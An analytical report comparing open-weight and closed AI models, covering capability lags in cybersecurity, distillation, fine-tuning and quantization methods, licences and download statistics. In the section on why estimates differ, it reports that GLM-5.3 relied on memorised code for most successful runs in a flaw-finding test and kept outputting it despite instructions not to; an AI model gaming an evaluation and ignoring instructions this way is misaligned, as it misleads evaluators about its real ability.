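In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to measuring models from different years with a single set of benchmarks. They argue that people design each benchmark to distinguish between the models that exist at the time, developers train towards it, and it stops being useful once all models score near the top. They do not name CAISI, but the objection applies to CAISI's trend lines, which put models from several years on one scale.

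CAISI's method partly corrects for questions that are too easy, because a question that every recent model answers correctly has little effect on their relative ratings. The method is more open to criticism for reducing each model to a single ability score. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly equals GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scores less than half as high on the hacking puzzles, so the lag depends on how much weight each subject gets. PortBench is also private, which keeps its answers out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking it.

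Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and choose new benchmarks for each. In the reasoning era, an open model took 8.5 months to catch OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current era, which they define by models that can carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, using mostly different tests, so the six-month figure for that model is fairly convincing. Their larger claim, that the catch-up time halves with each era, is based on three eras and on their own choice of models to compare.

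### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has more lag estimates than any other field. In the summer of 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag at four to seven months. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

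The short end of the range comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest are meant for people with no security background, and the hardest need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

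The longest estimates of the lag come from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it came out.

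AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. When a run stalls, it is also hard to tell whether the model lacked the skill for one step or lost track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

The token limit also affects the comparison. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The study rates each model by how long a human would need for the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.3-Codex's rating was 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Open models are much cheaper per token. A full run on AISI's network cost about $85 with either Claude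 Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker or defender with a fixed budget could therefore give an open model more attempts, and might find it closer to the closed models than these tests suggest.

Lyptus estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about 5.7 months. It also finds that the length of task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Together, these figures imply that open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can at the same date.

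The newest estimate is from October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads all open models on a cybersecurity version of the Capabilities Index, with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch found a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used 60 photographs of partly built furniture.

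| Estimate | Open model | Closed model it matched | Tests | Lag | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best at each score | Best at each score | Capabilities Index | 3 months | 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best on each day | Best on each earlier day | Capabilities Index | 4 months | 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | Nine benchmarks | 8 months | Given for scores only |
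| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 15 benchmarks | 6 months | Given for scores only |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 months | Given for scores only |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Four benchmarks for agents | 4.8 and 6 months | Two pairs of models |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 70 tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months | Network results weaker |
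| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | Best 6 to 7 months earlier | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | One open model |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from different counting rules. Under its stricter rule, Epoch's estimate for early 2026 is six months, the same as CAISI's for GLM-5.2. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro counts from the release of GPT-5, which remained the best model on Epoch's scores until Gemini 3 Pro replaced it in November 2025. A model released in April 2026 that was as good as GPT-5 would be about five months behind by Epoch's rule, which counts from that replacement, and eight by CAISI's.

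Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on benchmarks that are not public. It considers it plausible that their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues describe developers building many practice exercises that closely resemble a benchmark, which raises a model's score faster than its usefulness. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their own combined score, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

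Having seen the answers in training can also inflate a model's score. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original program can spot the flaw by comparing the two versions. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In other tests, the model repeatedly output remembered code even though Irregular had told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, which inflates their scores as well, so the effect on the lag between open and closed models is unclear.

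Private tests do not always show a long lag. On tasks that AISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind the best closed models. The same model was almost seven months behind when it had to attack a whole network, so the length of a task may matter as much as whether it is private.

The third difference is which closed models count. Epoch can only rate models with enough public test results, and it notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits in CAISI's tests.

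Lags measured from release dates also leave out the time that a finished model spends inside the company. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable, and conclude that long delays are not new and have not made the recent lag look shorter than it is. It makes sense to include the delay when comparing the skill of two laboratories, but not when asking how soon the public can download a capability that was previously available only through a company's paid service.

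### Distillation

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China give a blunter explanation for the short lag. They list as a finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. They add that some American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the answers token by token. The student can learn problem-solving methods that the teacher's developer found through expensive experiments.

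Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes, with distillation speeding this up. The pattern of the past few years fits this description, but it would also appear without distillation if followers learned from published research, such as DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1, hired experienced people or reasoned backwards from what the new model could do.

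To train a model on another model's answers, a developer also needs access to that other model. Ordinary customers could not use Mythos Preview, so fake customer accounts would not have given Z.ai its answers. Z.ai could have used other American models that were on sale, but it also had another method. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, specifically to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. A model trained this way can learn from whether its attempts succeed, without copying answers.

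Even proof that a company collected millions of answers would not show how many months it saved. To find out, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the collected answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the developers have the data and computing power to do this for their own flagship models. The committees also consulted American developers, which lose sales to the companies they accuse. Distillation has probably shortened the lag somewhat, but no one has measured whether it accounts for most of China's progress.

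### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

The House committees' second claim is easier to check. They write that an American developer found in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to take control of it.

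The developer was Anthropic. ExploitBench tests models on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7 percent). If all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, so these results don't show that either model is better. The real margin is probably wider, because ExploitBench has 41 flaws, which suggests ten attempts at each, and attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

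Z.ai's own figures are consistent with this. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, although the two set-ups may not be the same. The dates also fit, since Mythos Preview appeared in April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, which puts the models closer to four months apart than five.

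This is good evidence about only one benchmark, which covers one part of one browser. ExploitBench also did not exist when Anthropic built Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model at first, and that ExploitBench and a similar test, ExploitGym, were released soon afterwards. Z.ai was still working on GLM-5.3 when they came out and could have trained it on similar problems, though there is no evidence that Z.ai used ExploitBench itself. GLM-5.3 does have some skill outside the benchmark. Guided by Anthropic's researchers, it found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer.

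Newer closed models had already moved ahead. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 led only at an earlier stage of the work, finding known flaws, where it scored 84.5 percent on the CyberGym test and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model, but it had seen closed models begin to make this kind of progress in December 2025, with GPT-5.2.

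The committees also argue that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Epoch's cyber index, published the month before, had put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. If Epoch counted back from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both results can be right, because Anthropic tested how well the model builds one kind of exploit, while Epoch combined a wider set of cyber tests. A five-month lag is a fair upper estimate for exploit-building in Chrome's JavaScript engine but too short for GLM-5.3's cyber ability as a whole.

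## How released models are modified and reused

Lag figures describe open-weight models as their developers released them, but many users change a model before using it. They can train it for a particular task, shrink it to run on a smaller machine or combine it with another model. A model's adaptability is how easily, cheaply and lawfully users can make these changes, and it depends on the method, the hardware and the licence.

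### Full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on new examples. A law firm might collect ten thousand contracts, each paired with a summary its lawyers consider good. The training software adjusts all the model's weights, as in the original training. The firm then tests the model on contracts it left out of the training. Too much fine-tuning can make the model worse at other tasks, because they all depend on the same weights.

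Training a model takes much more memory than running it. During training, the software stores each weight along with its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages that steady the updates to the weight. A common set-up needs 16 bytes per weight for training, while running the model at 16-bit precision needs two. A model with 8 billion weights therefore takes about 128 gigabytes to train and 16 to run, plus memory for the text it is processing.

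### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, the software trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W' = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, 0.8 percent as many as W. Their product has the same shape as W, so the software can add it to W. Training usually starts with B set to zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original until the first step.

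At 16 bytes per trained weight, this matrix needs about 2 megabytes of training memory instead of 268. The software still has to load W, because every prediction uses it. An adapter is a small file, so a company can keep one copy of the base model and a separate adapter for each customer. The company can also add BA to W permanently and distribute the result as an ordinary model. The low rank limits how an adapter can change the model, so adapters tend to suit a new style or a narrow task better than a large body of new knowledge.

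Developers without suitable chips can fine-tune models through a paid service such as Tinker, from Thinking Machines. Hugging Face notes that all the models Tinker offered at first had open weights.

### Quantization

Quantization makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. The software splits each matrix into blocks and stores one scale for each block, along with a short code for each weight. A four-bit code has 16 possible values. If a block's scale is 0.1, the software stores the weights 0.12, −0.31 and 0.70 as 1, −3 and 7, then reads them back as 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7. Quantization adds no new skill, and the model's answers usually get worse as the number of bits falls.

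Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Storing them in the memory of 80-gigabyte chips takes 70 chips at 16 bits and 18 at 4 bits. A common 4-bit format also stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the model's size to about 1.6 terabytes. The model then fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer 288-gigabyte chips, and many companies and universities could buy or rent such a server.

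Most organisations with enough hardware to run Kimi K3 could also adapt it in a limited way, by quantizing the original weights to 4 bits and training only an adapter. This takes little more memory for the weights than running the model. Far fewer organisations could retrain the whole model, because full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per weight would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or about 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

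Quantization can shrink smaller models enough to run on a laptop. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, but Hugging Face lists a 1-bit version of one that takes 3.9 gigabytes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that the average downloaded model was 17 times as large in 2025 as in 2020, and that the use of quantization had grown fivefold.

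Many of these versions use GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that the number of GGUF repositories grew by 464 percent in seven months, while the number for Transformers, a widely used programming library, grew by 16 percent.

### Reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples requires someone to write good answers, while reinforcement learning only requires a way to score the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore suits work such as programming, where software can check the result. The developer gives the model a task, lets it try several times, scores each attempt, and changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

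In a common version, the training signal for attempt i is Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, where rᵢ is the attempt's score and r̄ is the group's average score. For example, if a model tries four times to fix a bug, two attempts might pass the tests and score 1 while two fail and score 0. The average is 0.5, so the passing attempts get a signal of +0.5 and the failing ones get −0.5. If all four pass, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model sometimes fails, and a company with many records of its customers' work has a good supply of them.

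### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. It usually works only for models with the same design, and best for those that started from the same base. If W₀ is the base and W₁ and W₂ are two fine-tuned versions, the merged matrix can be:

W = W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₀)

The numbers a and b set how much of each change to keep. If both are 1, a weight that started at 0.50 and became 0.56 in one version and 0.47 in the other ends up at 0.53. Someone could use this method on an ordinary computer to combine a model trained on medical text with one trained on Thai. The result can be worse than either of the two models, because changes that help with one task may interfere with the other.

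### What derivative counts include

Qwen is the most common base for new models. Hugging Face's summer report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models on the site, according to Constellation Research. That is 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, while Google's models had 82,506. From January to July 2026, between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day, or 7 to 8 percent of the roughly 2,500 models that people uploaded daily. At that rate, at least a quarter of all Qwen derivatives were less than eight months old.

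Alibaba claims about twice as many derivatives, more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). The CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, contrasts that total with the number "on Hugging Face alone", which suggests that Alibaba also counts models on other sites.

Many of the repositories contain an existing model in a new format. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54. If Hugging Face's total includes all of these conversions, they make up almost a fifth of it. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning.

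Lambert and Brand use a narrower count. They include a derivative only if its uploader tagged its base model, the base is among the models they track, and the derivative has more than five downloads. They exclude GGUF files and similar conversions for local use, but include adapters. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent. Format conversions alone therefore don't explain Qwen's lead, although some spam got through the filters in June 2024.

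Chinese developers together had 70 percent in February 2026, so those other than Alibaba, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, contributed only about one percentage point. Model size probably explains much of their small share, because few people have the hardware to adapt the very large models that several of them specialise in. Companies with more hardware do adapt these models, as most of the large American releases of early 2026 show.

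Neither count includes models that a company adapts and keeps private. One such model can have far more users than thousands of public repositories.

### Anysphere's Composer models

Anysphere, an American company, makes Cursor, a program for writing software with AI. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company made it.

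The team chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their programming knowledge, and how efficiently they ran. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The team first trained it further on a large collection of text, mostly code, in passages of 32,000 tokens and later 256,000. They then trained it briefly on example coding tasks.

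To test whether the extra code training helped, the team gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of the same training, then put each through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards.

Composer 2 then went through reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where it could read files, edit code and run commands. The rewards depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well organised. Training also produced some unwanted habits. At one point the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, so the team changed the rewards to discourage this.

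| Benchmark (scores in percent) | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing software) | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, Cursor's private test. Outsiders cannot check that gain, and it may not carry over to other programming because the tasks come from Cursor's own engineers and resemble the work the model practised. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scores less than a point above the 73.0 percent that Moonshot reports for the base model, Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, which is also public, it scores almost 11 points above Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5, so at least some of the improvement extends beyond Cursor's test.

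Cursor could also sell the resulting model for a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the model's price as $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

An adaptation on this scale takes a lot of computing power. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much computing power on its own training as Moonshot had used on the base model.

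Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same base. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's further training used 85 percent of the model's computing budget. If both percentages cover the same costs, Cursor's share rose to nearly six times the base model's.

The company then moved away from adapting other developers' models. By June 2026 SpaceX had bought Anysphere, and the two were training a model from scratch, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Kimi K2.5 had let Cursor sell its own competitive model before the company had the computing power to train one from scratch.

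### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore has used open weights for a national project. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It trained the earliest versions from scratch and later adapted Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

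The base model has 32 billion parameters. It takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 16 gigabytes when quantized to 4 bits, so a good laptop can run the quantized copy. This matters in a region where many potential users have no data centre.

AI Singapore could change base models because its regional-language texts and tests work with any of them. The changes to the weights do not transfer, since an adapter trained for one model's matrices is useless with another's. AI Singapore must therefore repeat the training after each switch, but it does not have to collect all the data again.

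### Licences

Of 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026, 59 percent use the Apache 2.0 licence, 22 percent use the MIT licence and the rest have other terms. Apache 2.0 and MIT both let anyone modify a model, sell the result and keep the changes private. Apache 2.0 also includes a patent licence.

American developers' licence terms are more varied. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft uses MIT for its Phi models. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. It also requires developers who distribute a model based on recent Llama versions to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name.

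Chinese licences are becoming stricter for the largest models. In July 2025, Willison found that Qwen models used Apache 2.0 and Z.ai's used MIT. The exception was Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose modified MIT licence required very large commercial products to display the model's name and did not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard. By late 2026, new licences required some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

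Most Chinese releases still have permissive licences, but some of the strongest do not. A count of licences can hide this change because it gives a small Qwen model the same weight as Kimi K3. New terms don't cancel rights that a developer has already granted, so a company can keep using an older model under its original licence. It has to decide whether a better model is worth the stricter conditions.

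Someone who merges models needs to follow all of their licences. Some governments also impose legal duties on people who modify a model, whatever its licence allows.

### How a derivative loses its origin

If one person quantizes a Qwen model, a second fine-tunes that copy and a third merges the result with another model, the final version's Hugging Face page leads back to Qwen only if every uploader tagged the base model correctly. Longpre and colleagues found the site's records of how models are related so incomplete that they hired people to trace the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models by hand.

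Intermediaries make the record harder to interpret even when the tags are correct. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that converts other developers' models for a desktop program, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 percent. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6 percent and Qwen's had 4.6 percent. Longpre and colleagues therefore credit downloads to the original developer in some analyses and to the uploader in others.

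When a company offers a reused model only through its own service, there may be no public record of where the model came from. The MIT and Apache licences require people who distribute copies to keep the original notices, but a company that runs the model on its own servers doesn't distribute copies, so its customers may see only the new name.

Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi K2.5, but the connection between the two models became public within two days. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees who examined the model with finding it, while The Indian Express credits users. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and Cursor named Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer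 2.5.

Outsiders identified Composer 2's base model quickly, partly because the product was prominent and Moonshot's staff had good reason to check. A customer-service chatbot from a small supplier would attract much less attention. If the supplier published the weights, an investigator could try to identify the base model by comparing them with those of known models, because fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the original values. Quantization and merging make that comparison harder. Without the weights, the investigator has to rely on the model's answers, which further training can also change.

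The House committee, which obtained documents and briefings from Anysphere, treats renamed models as a security problem because they can carry their original training into products that don't disclose the model's origin. A company that wants to avoid a particular developer's models therefore has to ask its suppliers which weights they started from, and often can't independently check the answer. The committee also notes that replacing these derivatives can take months.

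## How to measure the spread of capability

Anyone can copy an open-weight model or build it into a product without leaving a public record, so researchers cannot directly count the people who benefit from it. Instead, they count downloads or measure how much text a hosting service processes, and treat high numbers as a sign that the model's capability is spreading. This spread is called diffusion, but the term can mean four things, and the usual statistics measure only two of them.

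### Four meanings of diffusion

- Availability: the weights are on a public site, where anyone may copy them.
- Downloading: someone copies the files.
- Use: someone runs the model on real work, on their own machine or through a host.
- Gain in ability: the model lets someone do something that they could not do before.

Downloads, use and gains in ability can each happen without the others. Automated tests download models that nobody uses, and customers of a hosting service can run a model without downloading it. A company that switches from GPT-5.5 to the cheaper GLM-5.2 increases GLM-5.2's use, but it saves money without gaining a new ability.

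The gain depends on what the user already had:

gain = what they can do with the model − what they could do with their best alternative

An open model may add nothing for someone who already pays for a stronger closed one, but it can also add a lot even when it is the weaker model. The AI Wire reports that an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems, and that the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, whose safety guardrails blocked the work. The staff finished the job with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. Download and token counts cannot measure this kind of gain because they don't record what else the user could have used.

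### Chinese and American download shares

Four published comparisons put China ahead of the United States in downloads, but their figures for China's share of the total range from 17 to 56 percent. All four sort downloads by the developer's country, so they do not show where the people downloading the models live.

Longpre and colleagues report the lowest figures, 17.1 percent for China and 15.8 percent for the United States. They looked at models of every type created between August 2024 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out older models, because software keeps downloading them long after people stop using them. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its tests.

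Both shares are low because most downloads counted toward neither country. Models published by unaffiliated users made up 33.8 percent of downloads, and those published by international or online groups made up another 23.8 percent. One of these groups is lmstudio-community, so its converted copies of Qwen do not count as Chinese.

Hugging Face's spring report says Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and puts the American share at 36.5 percent. It is unclear which models these figures cover. Hugging Face writes only "downloads", while DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*, a Turkish news report, describes them as shares of large language model downloads.

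The third pair comes from a table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. It covers 2025 downloads of models in their first year, with China at 44.2 percent and the United States at 27.9 percent. The table credits the same research project as the paper by Longpre and colleagues, but it cannot use the same counting method, because its shares imply about 6.1 billion downloads in one year, while the paper's count is 2.2 billion over five years. The table probably comes from the project's public dashboard, which removes repeat downloads less carefully.

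Lambert and Brand give total downloads instead of shares. Among the language models they track, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times by March 2026, American models 723 million times, and European models 163 million times.

| Period | Models covered | China | United States | Chinese downloads per American download | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | All types, created in that year | 17.1% | 15.8% | 1.08 | Longpre and colleagues |
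| February 2025 to February 2026 | Unclear | 41% | 36.5% | 1.12 | Hugging Face; daily.dev |
| 2025 | Models in their first year | 44.2% | 27.9% | 1.58 | The Decoder |
| November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | 1.15 billion (56%) | 723 million (35%) | 1.59 | Lambert and Brand |

The ratios differ much less than the shares, because a ratio does not depend on how many downloads are attributed to other countries or to no country. Even so, China is slightly ahead by some ratios and far ahead by others.

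Timing is part of the answer. In Lambert and Brand's data, China's lead in total downloads was only 23 million in August 2025, when the period that Longpre and colleagues studied ended. By March 2026 it was more than 400 million.

Hugging Face's figures of 41 and 36.5 percent probably cover other types of model as well as language models, including the American models that sort or search text and images, which are small, old and still popular. If the figures covered only language models, they should be further apart. Lambert and Brand's Chinese total grew by about 1.05 billion and their American total by 546 million, a ratio of nearly two to one. Their figures cover almost the same twelve months as Hugging Face's, so timing does not explain the difference.

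Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from the later data, so some of the growth since then may be noise.

Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads counted for Chinese models. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

Qwen's download figures also need care. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's better-known figure of 3 billion includes other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Rai compares it with the Google and Meta figures, which cover only Hugging Face, so the comparison overstates Qwen's lead. Rai also describes the 3 billion as six months of downloads, while CCPIT describes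 it as a running total.

### Model size and downloads

Most downloads have little to do with frontier capability. Among repositories that declare their size, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion for about 1 percent, according to theCUBE Research. Software fetched one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, more than all the Chinese language models in Lambert and Brand's data had received since November 2023. The model converts sentences into numbers so that a program can search them, and it cannot hold a conversation. The AI Wire reports that thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026.

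Small language models also get more downloads than large ones. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are for models below 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. The gap between individual models is narrower. Hugging Face reports that a popular model with one to nine billion parameters gets only about four times as many downloads as a popular model above 100 billion.

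*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* found that American publishers led even among models above 7.5 billion parameters, the size range where Chinese publishers did best. American publishers had 43.1 percent of those downloads, Chinese publishers 31.8 percent, and European publishers 24 percent. Only five of the 50 publishers were Chinese, so the count leaves out smaller Chinese developers.

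A more capable model does not always get more downloads. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. A month later, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss had. Size probably explains much of the difference from gpt-oss, whose smaller version has 20 billion parameters and takes about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, while Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion and takes about 500. R1 is also too big for a home computer, so size does not explain why it had more downloads than Kimi K2 Thinking, but R1 had worldwide publicity.

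Download counts can also miss heavy use, since a company can serve all its customers from a single download. They probably understate the use of large models more than that of small ones, because small models run on many separate machines, each of which may download its own copy.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

Lambert and Brand designed the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to compare models of different sizes and ages. It divides a model's downloads by those of a popular model of similar size at the same age:

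RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m has received t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest number of downloads t days after release among popular models in the same size class, b. There are seven size classes, and mixture-of-experts models are classified by their total parameters. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place instead of the average because one hugely popular model can distort an average.

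OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads after 180 days and a score of 20.31, which implies that the tenth-placed model in its size class had about 1.06 million at that age. Models with similar downloads can score very differently if they are in different size classes. At 60 days, the small Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads and scored 4.09, while gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million and scored 13.68.

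| Model | Size class (parameters) | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100–250 billion | 13.09 | 21.68 | 20.31 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 100–250 billion | 1.19 | 0.78 | Not yet reached |
| GLM-5 | Above 250 billion | 20.21 | 7.43 | Not yet reached |
| Kimi K2.5 | Above 250 billion | 6.43 | 9.55 | Not yet reached |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Above 250 billion | 1.77 | 1.01 | 1.29 |
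| DeepSeek V3.2 | Above 250 billion | 0.52 | 0.59 | Not yet reached |

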